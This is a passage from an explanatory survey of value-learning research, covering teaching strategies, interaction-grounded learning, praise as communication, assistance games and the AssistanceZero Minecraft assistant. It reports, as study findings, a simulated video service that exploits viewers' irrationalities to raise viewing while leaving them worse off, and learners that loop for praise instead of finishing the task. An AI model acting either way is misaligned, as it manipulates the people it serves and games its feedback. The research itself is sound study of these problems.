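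A service that knew both the preferences and the irrationalities got users to finish about 77% of its videos but left them worse off by about 2.4 a day. A service that chose the video the user would like best got them to finish only 46% but left them better off by about 3. Among the services that maximised viewing, the one that began with only the irrationalities did the most harm at first and improved as it learned the preferences, while the one that began with only the preferences did the least harm at first and got worse as it learned the irrationalities.

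Gorman and Armstrong conclude that learning values directly is better than learning biases and deducing values from behaviour. The simulation gives only limited support for this, because its formulas already assume that tricks attract viewers without benefiting them. It also shows that knowing users' preferences isn't enough, since the service that knew everything still harmed its users. Whether a service harmed or benefited them depended on what it was trying to maximise. A service that aimed at the user's objective could use the same knowledge of cliffhangers to discount evenings when the user kept watching only because of one.

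## Learning how a person teaches and what their signals mean

A viewer who picks four westerns for fun gives the film service evidence of their tastes without meaning to. People also signal on purpose, to teach an agent what they want, and the same signal can then mean something different. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction*, give the example of a human driver who slows down in front of a self-driving car. The driver may be showing the car that it should slow down too, or inviting it to overtake.

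To interpret the signal, the car needs the driver's *teaching strategy*, φ, the policy a person uses to choose signals when they mean to teach. Engineers usually program one strategy in advance and apply it to every user. Losey and O'Malley's robot instead learns each user's strategy during the task.

### Updating the objective and the strategy together

The robot starts with a probability for every combination of an objective θ and a strategy φ. When the person takes action u in state x, the robot multiplies each combination's probability by the chance that such a person would have taken that action:

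new b(θ, φ) ∝ b(θ, φ) × π(u | x, θ, φ)

Here b is the robot's belief, π is the person's policy, and ∝ means that the robot rescales the results to add up to one. To get its belief about the objective alone, it adds up the probabilities over all strategies. This amounts to using the likelihood

P(u | x, θ) = sum over φ of π(u | x, θ, φ) × b(φ | θ)

Simpler robots use the same formula with different weights b(φ | θ). A robot that assumes a single strategy puts all the weight on one φ. A robot with a fixed prior spreads the weight over several strategies but never changes it. The joint robot revises the weights after every signal and keeps a separate set for each θ, because the same signals can suggest different strategies depending on what the person wants.

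### Four screws

Suppose a robot has to sort screws of lengths 1 to 4 into short and long. A screw is short if its length is at most θ, which is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4. The person teaches by pointing to a short screw. They either always point to the longest short screw or point to a short screw at random, and these two ways of teaching are equally likely.

The person points to the screw of length 2, which rules out θ = 1. If θ = 2, a person who picks the longest would always point there, and a person who picks at random would do so half the time, so the likelihood is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × ½ = 0.75. If θ is 3 or 4, only the random strategy could produce this signal, and the likelihoods are 0.5 × ⅓ ≈ 0.17 and 0.5 × ¼ = 0.125. Rescaling gives probabilities of 0.72, 0.16 and 0.12 for θ = 2, 3 and 4.

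The person then points to the screw of length 1. Someone who always picks the longest short screw would not point to 2 and then to 1, so this person must be picking at random. The table gives the probabilities that four robots assign to θ = 2, 3 and 4.

| What the robot assumes about the strategy | After the person points to 2 | After they then point to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always the longest short screw | 1, 0, 0 | No value of θ fits |
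| Always a random short screw | 0.46, 0.31, 0.23 | 0.59, 0.26, 0.15 |
| Even odds, never revised | 0.72, 0.16, 0.12 | 0.81, 0.12, 0.07 |
| Even odds, revised jointly with θ | 0.72, 0.16, 0.12 | 0.59, 0.26, 0.15 |

The joint robot becomes less sure of θ after the second signal because it has learned how the person teaches. The first signal was strong evidence for θ = 2 mainly because the person might have been pointing to the longest short screw. The second signal rules that out, so the robot now interprets both signals as random picks, exactly as a robot that knew the strategy from the start would.

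The robot with the fixed prior mistakenly becomes *more* sure. Its likelihood would be correct for someone who tossed a coin before each signal to choose a strategy, so the robot still counts the first signal as a possible "longest short screw" after the second has ruled that out.

The difference can affect what the robot does. Suppose that putting a short screw in with the long ones is twice as bad as the opposite error. The robot should then treat the screw of length 3 as short if the probability that it is short exceeds one third. The joint robot estimates that probability at 0.41 and puts the screw with the short ones. The robot with the fixed prior estimates it at 0.19 and puts the screw with the long ones.

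### What the simulations tested

Losey and O'Malley simulated a noisier version of this task with 100,000 users. Under one strategy, users tended to point to screws close to the boundary between short and long. Under the other, they pointed to screws at random, favouring short ones by nine to one. After each signal the robot sorted ten screws, and then the same user gave another signal.

When the two strategies were equally common, the joint robot made fewer errors than robots that always assumed one strategy, and fewer than a robot with a fixed prior. After a single signal, it did no better than the robot with a fixed prior because it had not yet been able to revise its own prior.

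Losey and O'Malley also gave the robot a wrong prior of even odds, although 90% of users pointed near the boundary. A robot that never revised those odds did worse than one that assumed everyone pointed near the boundary. The joint robot recovered, and its performance approached that of a robot that knew each user's strategy.

These results are close to what the mathematics guarantees, because every simulated user followed one of the two strategies on the robot's list. Bayes' rule corrects a wrong prior as long as the prior gives the truth some probability. The simulation shows that this correction can happen within a few signals, but it doesn't show that real people teach in either of these ways.

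A second simulation had users mark every square of an 8-by-8 grid with the move they would make there. Each user's strategy was a number between −1 and 1. A user at 0 was an ordinary Boltzmann chooser, while positive values drew the user towards neighbouring squares with high rewards and negative values towards those with low rewards. The joint robot lost less reward than robots that assumed −1 or 1 for everyone, at every level of user reliability and task complexity tested. But Losey and O'Malley did not include a robot that assumed 0, the standard model and the natural guess for users spread evenly between the extremes. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much a designer would gain over usual practice.

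Losey and O'Malley also had some users make random moves, which the robot's model did not include. The robot's estimate of these users' strategies got worse, but it still chose actions about as well as a robot that was given their strategies. This is encouraging, though random errors are the easiest kind to tolerate. Losey and O'Malley acknowledge that a person's strategy may not be on the robot's list, and suggest that designers extend the list using data from earlier users. They also assume that each person keeps one strategy throughout, whatever the robot does. This leaves out people who choose signals by predicting how the robot will interpret them, and people whose strategy shifts over time.

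The list also has to leave out some strategies. Suppose we add a person who points to the shortest screw that doesn't count as short, as a warning. If someone keeps pointing to the screw of length 3, they may then mean that 3 is the longest short screw, or that 3 is already too long. Both kinds of person would point there every time, so repeated pointing would never change the odds between θ = 3 and θ = 2.

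### When the agent can't tell "yes" from "no"

In the last example, a robot sees a signal clearly but doesn't know whether it expresses approval or rejection. This happens in practice when people use their own words, gestures or brain signals. *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (Lopes and Montesano, 2014) surveys ways for agents to seek out information. It includes work by Lopes and colleagues (2011) and Grizou and colleagues (2013) on robots that receive instructions in unknown symbols. Such a robot has to learn the task and the meanings of the symbols at the same time.

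For example, a person wants one of three objects and responds to whatever the robot brings with one of two sounds, "ta" or "po". The robot brings the mug and hears "ta", then the bowl and hears "po", then the plate and hears "ta".

| If the person wants | "ta" meant | "po" meant |
|---|---|---|
| The mug | Yes for the mug, no for the plate | No |
| The bowl | No both times | Yes |
| The plate | No for the mug, yes for the plate | No |

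Only the bowl gives each sound a consistent meaning. The robot has learned the objective and two words of the person's language without being told either. If the person sometimes made mistakes, the robot would need more attempts and would look for the object that gave the sounds the most consistent meanings.

With only a mug and a bowl, the method fails. The robot hears "ta" for the mug and "po" for the bowl, so either the person wants the mug and "ta" means yes, or they want the bowl and "po" means yes. Repeating the test only produces the same sounds. The third object helped because the robot knew that the person wanted only one object, so the rarer sound had to mean yes.

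### Interaction-grounded learning

*Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) turns this idea into a general method. Its intended applications include a prosthetic arm that adapts to its user's control signals and a speaker that learns how its owner expresses annoyance. Brain–computer interfaces usually need long sessions with labelled examples before use, and a patient who is conscious but can't move or speak may be unable to provide the labels.

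In each round the agent sees a situation, takes an action and receives some feedback y, such as a recording of brain activity. The agent never observes whether the action was right or wrong. It has to learn a policy π and a *decoder* d, which converts feedback into a guess between 0 (wrong) and 1 (right).

The agent can't just look for the policy and decoder with the highest decoded score, because a decoder that interprets all feedback as "right" would always win. Xie and colleagues instead maximise the amount by which a policy's decoded score exceeds that of a policy known to be bad, such as choosing at random. Under their assumptions, this difference equals

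(V(π) − V(random)) × (average of d after right actions − average of d after wrong actions)

where V is the proportion of actions that are right. The product is large when the policy is good and the decoder is correct, since both factors are then positive. It can also be large when the policy is bad and the decoder is reversed, since two negative factors multiply to a positive number. An agent that settled on the second answer would do what the person least wanted and interpret every complaint as praise.

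The method avoids this if the correct answer scores higher than the reversed one. The two scores are easy to calculate if we assume that the feedback lets a decoder distinguish right from wrong perfectly.

| Actions available | Best policy, correct decoder | Worst policy, reversed decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Ten, one of them right | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Three, one of them right | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Two, one of them right | 0.5 | 0.5 |
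| Five, four of them right | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The third row is the mug and bowl again. In the fourth row, most actions are acceptable, and the method would choose the reversed answer.

Three assumptions therefore keep "yes" and "no" from being swapped:

- The feedback contains some information about whether the action was right.
- Once we know whether the action was right, the feedback doesn't depend on the situation or on which action it was.
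- Random actions are wrong often enough for the correct answer to score higher.

The third assumption, that the person would reject most of what a random agent does, breaks the symmetry. As with Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed pair (−p, −R), the agent needs a premise from outside the data. This one is modest, and a designer can often check it. When there are only two sensible actions, the designer could make the assumption hold by adding a third that nobody would want.

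Xie and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits. The agent had to name the digit in an image, and then received an image of a one if it was right or a zero if it was wrong, without being told what either meant. After 60,000 random guesses, it could name 82% of new digits correctly. An agent that was told whether each guess was right reached 86%, so not knowing what the feedback meant lowered accuracy by only four percentage points. An agent that saw the correct answer every time reached 91%.

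Xie and colleagues show that sorting the feedback into two groups first, and then deciding which group means "right", can fail even with unlimited data. They imagine ten users who give feedback as images of digits. The first shows a zero when the agent is right and any other digit when it is wrong, the second shows a one when it is right, and so on. If the agent guesses at random among ten answers, every digit appears a tenth of the time with every user. The agent can't distinguish the users by the images alone, so it must look at which actions led to which images.

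The method needs a lot of data before it can reliably tell which signals mean "yes" and which mean "no". In a version that learned as it went, the agent began with 4,000 random guesses. Few people would tolerate that many random movements from a prosthetic arm.

The second assumption is also demanding. A person watching an arm reach left may produce different brain activity from one watching it reach right, whether or not they are pleased. Suppose there are ten actions and the feedback reveals which one the agent took. A decoder could then classify any trace of action 3 as approval, and a policy that always took action 3 would get a decoded score of 1, compared with 0.1 for random choice. That difference of 0.9 is the same as for the correct answer in the table. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* (Xie, Saran and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that works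 even when the feedback contains the action, however it is encoded. The paper supports the algorithm with theoretical guarantees and large experiments, though the experiments were built from labelled data sets and not from people's own signals.

### Praise depends on how the learner was doing

An agent that recognises a signal as praise may still not know what to infer about the action. Many methods assume that people judge an action by whether it fits the behaviour they are trying to teach. Under that assumption, the same action should get the same response whatever the learner has done before.

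MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this assumption in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. They asked people recruited online to train a virtual dog to walk to a goal as fast as possible without crossing some green squares. After each step, participants moved a slider between an electric shock (−50) and praise and treats (50). In the first two rounds, the dog walked badly, passably or well, depending on the group. In the third round, every dog took the same passable route, a detour around the green squares. The table shows how participants judged the first step of that route.

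| What the dog did in the first two rounds | Mean response | Median response |
|---|---|---|
| Walked straight through the green squares | 9.8 | 24 |
| Took the detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Took the shortest permitted route | −10.8 | −18 |

People whose dog had been doing worse praised the same step that the other two groups punished. The first group's mean feedback is only just distinguishable from zero, but it is clearly different from that of the other two groups.

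MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback reflects an action's *advantage*, meaning how much better it is than what the learner would usually do:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then behaving as usual, and V(s) is the value of behaving as usual from s onward. Suppose crossing the green squares is worth 0, the detour 6 and the shortest permitted route 10. A dog that always crosses the green squares gets 6 − 0 = +6 when it first takes the detour. Once it takes the detour half the time, the praise falls to 6 − 3 = +3, and once it always takes the detour, to 0. A dog that has learned to always take the shortest permitted route gets 6 − 10 = −4 for the same detour.

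The advantage explains why praise for one action can turn into blame, but it doesn't match the experiment exactly. It predicts feedback of about zero for a dog that takes the detour again after taking it twice, but the dog received −18.3. Participants may have been punishing its failure to improve.

MacGlashan and colleagues built the idea into an algorithm called COACH, which makes an action more likely after praise, less likely after blame, and leaves its likelihood unchanged after silence. They compared it with TAMER, an earlier method that treats each response as an estimate of a fixed value for the action and picks the action with the highest estimate. On a wheeled robot, COACH learned all five behaviours they tried in under two minutes each, while TAMER learned only the three simplest. One of the researchers trained the robot using techniques that suited COACH, so the comparison was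 not neutral.

One of their tests shows how misinterpreting praise can undo learning. They trained the robot with TAMER to stay still when it saw a ball, giving many rewards in quick succession, and to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both objects, it correctly stayed still. The trainer then gave it a single reward for staying still, and it moved forward. One reward was less than TAMER had predicted from the earlier bursts, so its estimate of the value of staying fell below that of moving.

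*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) combines COACH with deep neural networks. Like earlier work, it treats feedback as a judgement of how the learner's recent behaviour compares with the behaviour the trainer wants.

### Praise as a message

An agent can make a more basic mistake by trying to get as much praise as possible instead of learning from it. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) describes a dog, Fido, whose owner wants him to follow a garden path into the house without stepping on the flowerbeds. She gives him a biscuit for every step along the path towards the house. If Fido takes each biscuit to mean "that was correct", he learns the route. If he wants as many biscuits as possible, he should keep walking back and forth along the path and never enter the house.

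Suppose the house is four steps away, each correct step earns 1 and each step back costs 0.5. Going straight in earns 4. If Fido has ten steps before the session ends, he can step forward and back three times before going in, and earn 5.5. With no limit on the number of steps, he never has a reason to go in. Ho and colleagues call this kind of loop a *positive reward cycle*. The owner could remove it by punishing each backward step as much as she rewards a forward one, or by rewarding Fido only when he enters the house.

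Whether people remove such cycles is therefore evidence of what they think praise is for. In the first experiment, 39 participants rated single steps by 24 dogs on a scale from a shock (−1) to treats (1). The researchers also asked which combinations of reward and punishment a dog would enjoy overall, so they could identify cycles by each participant's own standards. Of the 39, 36 created at least one cycle. In a typical case, a dog that walked up the path and back through the flowerbeds to its starting point would have earned a net reward of 1.2.

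People might still withdraw the rewards as the dog improves. In a longer version, the dog performed the task perfectly for seven consecutive days. Average praise for the correct steps along the path fell from about 0.9 to a little over 0.4, and the walk through the flowerbeds no longer earned a clearly positive net reward. This partial decline falls between the two accounts of praise. Praise that tracked advantage would disappear, because the advantage of an action the dog always takes is zero, while a simple "correct" signal would not fade at all.

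In the third set of experiments, 540 people trained programs that learned from their feedback. Some programs were designed to collect as much reward as possible. Others treated feedback as evidence of which behaviour the teacher wanted, and used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each target behaviour given all the feedback so far.

Participants taught both kinds of program to stay on the path. They could reliably teach only the second kind to go into the house, while the reward collectors tended to walk back and forth for more praise. Simulated teachers who used rewards as incentives could teach every program the full task, so the reward collectors were capable of learning it. Programs that were better at maximising reward were generally harder for people to train. The participants did not adapt by giving the reward collectors less praise for steps along the path. The result was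 similar when the learner appeared as a four-year-old child instead of a dog.

These learners were all virtual, and participants gave up nothing by praising them. A parent who had to hand out real sweets might notice the cycle sooner. But the participants' habit makes sense if they expected the learner to work out what they meant, as a person would. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it conveys the same message.

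Collecting praise and interpreting it lead to the same choice when the learner makes only one. If a dog has to press one of several levers once, the lever that earns a biscuit is also the correct one. Collecting praise becomes a problem in tasks with many steps, where an agent can return to an earlier point and earn the same approval again.

Even if praise is a message, people can mean different things by it. Ho and colleagues grouped 39 participants by their pattern of feedback. Fifteen rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 seemed to judge whether the dog was somewhere it was allowed to be, so they praised any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction. The other eight fell into smaller groups.

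Teachers also differ in what they mean by silence. MacGlashan and colleagues describe an earlier method, SABL, that can learn how often a trainer gives explicit praise or blame. If a trainer scolds 90% of mistakes but praises only 20% of correct actions, silence is eight times as likely after a correct action as after a mistake. If a trainer praises often and rarely scolds, silence suggests a mistake.

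An agent can treat these habits as teaching strategies and apply Losey and O'Malley's update to them. Suppose the person praises it for stepping back along the path. If a teacher who judges correctness would praise that step by mistake 5% of the time, and one who judges permission would praise it 80% of the time, even odds become 16 to 1 in favour of the second. The agent should then stop treating praise on the path as a sign that it is going the right way. It needs a different signal, such as the person's reaction when it reaches the door, to find out where they want it to go.

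## People who choose their signals to be informative

A person who points to a screw or praises a dog wants the learner to draw a conclusion. If the person has some idea of how the learner reasons, they can pick the signal most likely to lead it to the right conclusion. A learner that expects this can infer more from each signal. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) combines the person and the learner in one model, which researchers now usually call an *assistance game*.

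### The assistance game

The game has two players, a person H and a robot R, and consists of:

- a set of states S, and sets of actions A_H for the person and A_R for the robot
- a rule T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) for how likely each next state is, given the current state and both actions
- a set Θ of possible objectives, and a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) that depends on the objective θ
- a probability P₀(s, θ) for each combination of starting state and objective
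- a discount γ

The starting state and θ are drawn from P₀. Both players know P₀, but only the person sees θ. At each step, both players see the state, act, see each other's actions and receive the same reward. A solution is a pair of policies that maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards.

The robot's payoff is the person's reward, but the robot doesn't adopt the person's tastes. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, a robot that watches someone in the morning should learn to bring them coffee, not to want coffee itself. Neither player is rewarded for teaching or learning itself. The person teaches because a better-informed robot is more useful, and the robot watches, asks or defers for the same reason.

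Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of policies is equivalent to a planning problem for a single agent that can't see θ, so the robot can discard the history of the game as long as it keeps its current belief about θ. But the best pair represents what the person and the robot could do if they agreed on their policies before the person saw θ. People rarely make such agreements with robots, and the paper leaves this coordination problem to future work.

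### Why doing the task well isn't the best lesson

IRL usually assumes that a person demonstrates a task by doing it as well as possible. A small game shows why someone who knows that the robot is learning should sometimes demonstrate it differently. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The person makes two items in any combination, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

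Someone who ignores the robot makes two of whichever item they value more, and makes one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5. A robot that expects this will make 90 of an item if the person made two of it, or 50 of each if the person made one of each. Suppose θ = 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples.

| The person makes | The robot then makes | Value of the person's items | Value of the robot's items |
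|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 90 staples | 1.02 | 45.9 |
| One of each | 50 of each | 1.00 | 50 |

The person loses 0.02 on their own turn by making one of each but gains 4.1 on the robot's. In general, making two staples leads to a total of 92 × (1 − θ) and making one of each leads to 51, so one of each is better once θ exceeds 41/92, or about 0.45. By symmetry, it stops being better once θ exceeds 51/92, or about 0.55. The average θ in that range is 0.5, so a robot that knows the person reasons this way still makes 50 of each when it sees one of each, and neither player has a reason to change strategy.

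Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested this on a grid where landmarks made nearby squares better or worse. A simulated person steered the robot for the first half of the game. The robot then inferred the person's objective with a standard IRL algorithm and acted alone from a random square. Some simulated people collected as much reward as they could, while the others gave up some reward to make the features of their path resemble what the robot would expect from someone with their objective.

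Across 500 random objectives, the robot had lower regret and a more accurate estimate of the reward after learning from the instructive paths, both with 3 landmarks and with 10. In one example, the first kind of demonstrator went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. The instructive demonstrator visited both good areas. These simulated teachers knew which algorithm the robot was running, but few real users would.

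A follow-up varied how reliable the robot expected the person to be and found that instructive teaching worked best at an intermediate level. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a path, while one that expects perfect behaviour can't distinguish between the many objectives that explain the path equally well.

### Reasoning about each other's reasoning

The best signal depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the right interpretation depends on how the person chooses signals. To avoid an endless regress, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) look in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* for a fixed point, where the person's way of choosing and the robot's way of interpreting are each correct given the other. They call the person *pedagogic* and the robot *pragmatic*, a term from the study of how listeners work out what speakers mean.

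Two equations define the fixed point:

P(a_H | s, b, a_R, θ) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ))

new b(θ) ∝ b(θ) × P(a_H | s, b, a_R, θ)

Here b is the robot's belief, and Q is the total reward the pair can expect if the person takes action a_H now. The first equation is the Boltzmann formula, but Q includes the effect of the person's action on the robot's belief and therefore on what the robot does next. An action can have a high Q just because it is informative. The second equation is Bayes' rule. Since Q and the robot's belief update depend on each other, Fisac and colleagues solve for both together, working backwards from the last step.

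In one example, a person wants soup but the robot thinks they want salad. The person waits for one turn. A robot that uses ordinary IRL still fails to work out the recipe after seeing this. The pragmatic robot sees the same action and reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, so this person must want soup.

With four possible recipes, Fisac and colleagues calculated how often the pair would cook the right one.

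| Reliability of the person | Ordinary IRL | Pedagogic person, pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Always picks the best action | 71% | 100% |

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives a much faster way to solve such games. Earlier methods had to consider every rule by which a person might match actions to objectives. With three actions and six recipes as the possible objectives, there are 3⁶ = 729 such rules at each step. Because the person knows the objective θ, the planner can calculate the person's best action directly once it has fixed the robot's future responses. This cut the time to solve a game with three recipes from over six minutes to about a tenth of a second.

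In one solution, a person can signal by doing nothing. A sandwich and a soup both need bread and meat, but only the soup needs tomatoes. A person who wants soup prepares tomatoes, while a person who wants a sandwich waits. Preparing bread would be more useful if the robot already knew the recipe, but since it doesn't, it might take the bread as a sign of soup. When the person waits instead, the robot can infer that tomatoes aren't needed.

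### What the solution assumes about the person

Malik and colleagues also showed that the person doesn't have to be a Boltzmann chooser. Their policy can be any function of the Q-values, which leaves room for many kinds of mistake. The solution still makes four assumptions:

- The person knows θ, and it doesn't change during the game.
- They judge each action partly by how the robot will respond, which requires a good idea of what the robot currently believes.
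- The robot knows the function that turns the person's Q-values into action probabilities, including β if they are a Boltzmann chooser.
- If several fixed points exist, both players use the same one.

The third assumption raises the planner problem again. An assistance game gives the robot a good reason to learn θ, but the designer still has to specify how θ leads to the person's behaviour.

Fisac and colleagues illustrate the fourth with a person who asks for a red or blue object by pressing a red or blue button. Pressing the button that matches the object's colour is a consistent convention, but so is always pressing the other button. People tend to settle on the more obvious convention, though the equations give no reason to prefer it.

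Malik and colleagues tested some violations of these assumptions in simulations with four recipes. When the person took the robot's learning into account, the pair made the right meal more than 90% of the time, even if the person chose noisily. When the person acted as if the robot weren't learning, success fell to about 70%, or 40% if they also chose noisily. The benefit therefore depends heavily on whether people actually teach the robot.

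### Do people teach this way?

Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Showing versus Doing* (2016), compared people who were showing a task with people who were just doing it. To see why the two might differ, imagine teaching someone what "even numbers" means with three examples. The sets {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202} both fit, but the first could easily suggest that the answer is "the number 2". Ho and colleagues' model assumes that a teacher picks a path j with probability

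P(j | R) ∝ P(observer infers R | j)^α

where α measures how strongly the teacher favours informative paths.

In their first experiment, 59 participants moved around a grid with three possible goals. Some only had to reach the goal, while others had to show a partner where it was. For two of the goals, one route was less likely to suggest a different goal. Participants who were showing a partner the goal took that route an average of 1.82 times out of three, compared with 1.05 for those who only had to reach it.

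In the second experiment, 58 participants crossed a grid of coloured tiles. Each of three colours was either safe or deducted 2 points per step, which gives eight possible reward functions. Participants in the showing group earned points for their own walk, plus the points another person would earn in a new grid after watching that walk. They often walked in loops over safe colours, returning to squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 in the other group. They also spent more of their time on coloured tiles, the ones a learner would be unsure about. The two groups earned about the same from their own walks.

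A standard IRL algorithm that didn't account for teaching recovered the reward function better from the showing group's paths. A designer can therefore benefit from people's teaching without building a pragmatic robot. But these participants thought they were teaching another person, and they might teach a robot differently. Malik and colleagues found encouraging signs of teaching in a pilot study with a robot, but they describe the results as very preliminary.

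People also adapt what they say to what the listener will have to do. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, distinguish *instructions*, which name an action, from *descriptions*, which give the value of a feature. A guide to mushroom picking can say "take the spotted red one" or "spots are good". If the listener will visit H patches and the guide can see only the first, the model scores each utterance by

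(1/H) × (reward in this patch) + (1 − 1/H) × (average reward in a future patch)

For example, suppose an instruction earns the listener 2 points now and 0.4 in each later patch, while a description earns 1.5 now and 1 in each later patch. The instruction is better if there is only one patch, but over four patches it earns 3.2 points and the description earns 4.5.

Sumers and colleagues asked participants to advise 28 imaginary tourists who would visit one, two or four patches. The 99 participants who passed the checks produced 2,772 utterances. All but three participants used both instructions and descriptions. They favoured instructions for tourists visiting one patch and descriptions for the others. They departed from the model by regularly choosing true descriptions, even though an exaggerated one, such as giving spots a value of 2 when the true value is 1, can lead a tourist to better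 choices.

### When the robot can't tell whether someone is teaching

The evidence suggests that people teach when asked to, but a robot seldom knows whether an action was meant as a lesson. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) ask whether it is worse to mistake a literal person for a teacher or a teacher for a literal person.

Suppose a robot knows that it is allowed to walk on the pavement and assigns a 50% chance to also being allowed on the grass. It watches a person take the pavement. If walking on the grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If it is not allowed, both kinds of person take the pavement.

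- A robot that assumes a literal person calculates (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × 1) = 1/3, so it leaves a one-in-three chance that grass is fine.
- A robot that assumes a pedagogic person calculates (½ × 0) / (½ × 0 + ½ × 1) = 0, so it rules grass out.

If the robots are wrong about the person, the first concludes too little and the second too much.

Milli and Dragan prove that one of these mismatches never leads to a worse result than the other. Let H₀ be the literal person and R₀ the robot that responds best to them. Let H₁ be a pedagogic person, who does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does, and R₁ the robot that responds best to H₁. If U is the shared payoff, then

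U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The first inequality holds because R₁ is the best response to H₁, the second because H₁ improves on H₀ when the robot is R₀, and the third because R₀ is the best response to H₀. In any game where both players share a payoff, a literal robot with a pedagogic person therefore does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal person. The proof assumes only that the person's teaching doesn't lower the payoff, so the person doesn't have to be rational.

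We can add payoffs to the grass example. Suppose that a shortcut across the grass is worth 10 if grass is fine and costs 4 if it isn't. After seeing the person on the pavement, the literal robot expects to gain 10/3 − 8/3, or about 0.7, so it takes the shortcut. The pedagogic robot stays on the pavement. Averaged over both possibilities about the grass, the payoffs are:

| | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
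|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic person | 3 | 5 |
| Literal person | 3 | 2.5 |

The literal robot has the better worst case, 3 against 2.5, and the theorem guarantees that its worst case is never lower than the pedagogic robot's. But in this example the pedagogic robot does better on average if more than one person in five is pedagogic, because treating a pedagogic person as literal loses 2, while treating a literal person as pedagogic loses only 0.5. The theorem supports the literal assumption for a cautious designer, but a designer who knows how common teaching is could reasonably choose the pedagogic one.

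### The test on human data

Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on the paths from Ho and colleagues' coloured-tile experiment. Each robot had to guess which of the eight reward functions the participant had. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with literal participants than the literal robot did with pedagogic ones. Even with participants who were trying to teach, the literal robot was slightly more accurate than the pedagogic one, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. The pedagogic robot was better with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly.

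One explanation is that some participants who were supposed to teach just did the task. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of people in the doing group, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of the showing group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's barely changed. This explains only part of the result, because at 90% the pedagogic robot would still have been more accurate than the literal one. Real teachers must also differ from the model in ways that nobody has identified.

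A mixture of literal and pedagogic behaviour predicted people's paths far better than either alone, but a robot that used the mixture inferred their objectives no better than the pedagogic robot did. Milli and Dragan give a small example of how this can happen. Suppose one signal is twice as common in the data under objective B as under objective A. A model that treats it as equally common under both can't use it to tell A from B. If this model is very accurate about other signals, it can still predict the data better overall than a model that gets the two-to-one ratio right.

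Sumers and colleagues had more success with a listener that inferred the guide's horizon along with the reward function, much as Losey and O'Malley's robot inferred a teaching strategy. It beat listeners that assumed a horizon of one patch or of four. The reward functions it inferred earned an average of 0.94 points in a future patch, slightly more than the 0.93 for a listener that knew the true horizon, but the listener that knew the horizon did slightly better when both went on to learn by trial and error. This result may differ from Milli and Dragan's because a sentence gives a clearer sign of the speaker's purpose. A description suggests that the speaker is thinking about future patches, while a path along the pavement could come from either kind of person.

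### A human model learned from data

The cooking games had only a few possible recipes. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant for a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible objectives. The game is a version of Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks, in which a person builds a house and the assistant helps without knowing the plan. Correctly placing or removing a block earns 1 point, and each mistake loses 1. The assistant uses a neural network to predict the finished house and the person's next actions, then searches through possible moves to choose its own.

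Laidlaw and colleagues avoid the recursion by choosing a human model first and training the assistant to respond to it. They compared eight models. Two were trained only to earn reward, and one of these approximated a Boltzmann chooser. Three were trained to imitate recordings of five people building houses, half the time alone and half with an experienced player helping. The last three used a method called piKL to combine imitation with planning. The table gives the best model of each imitation type.

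| Human model | Prediction error on real people's actions when building alone | Share of the house built alone in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only, approximately Boltzmann | 12.2 | 99% |
| Reward only, with search | 6.9 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.9 | 41% |
| Imitation with planning | 2.0 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The models designed only to earn reward predicted people badly and built much too fast. Imitation predicted individual actions best, but its small errors accumulated and it fell behind. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore chose imitation with planning. With this simulated person, the assistant built about a quarter of the house and reduced the person's actions from 245 to 179.

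They then tested the assistant with real people. Each participant built the same house once for practice and then four more times in random order: alone, with the new assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human. Participants rated the new assistant's helpfulness at an average of 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone. Several were impressed that the assistant removed similar blocks after they broke one or two wrong ones.

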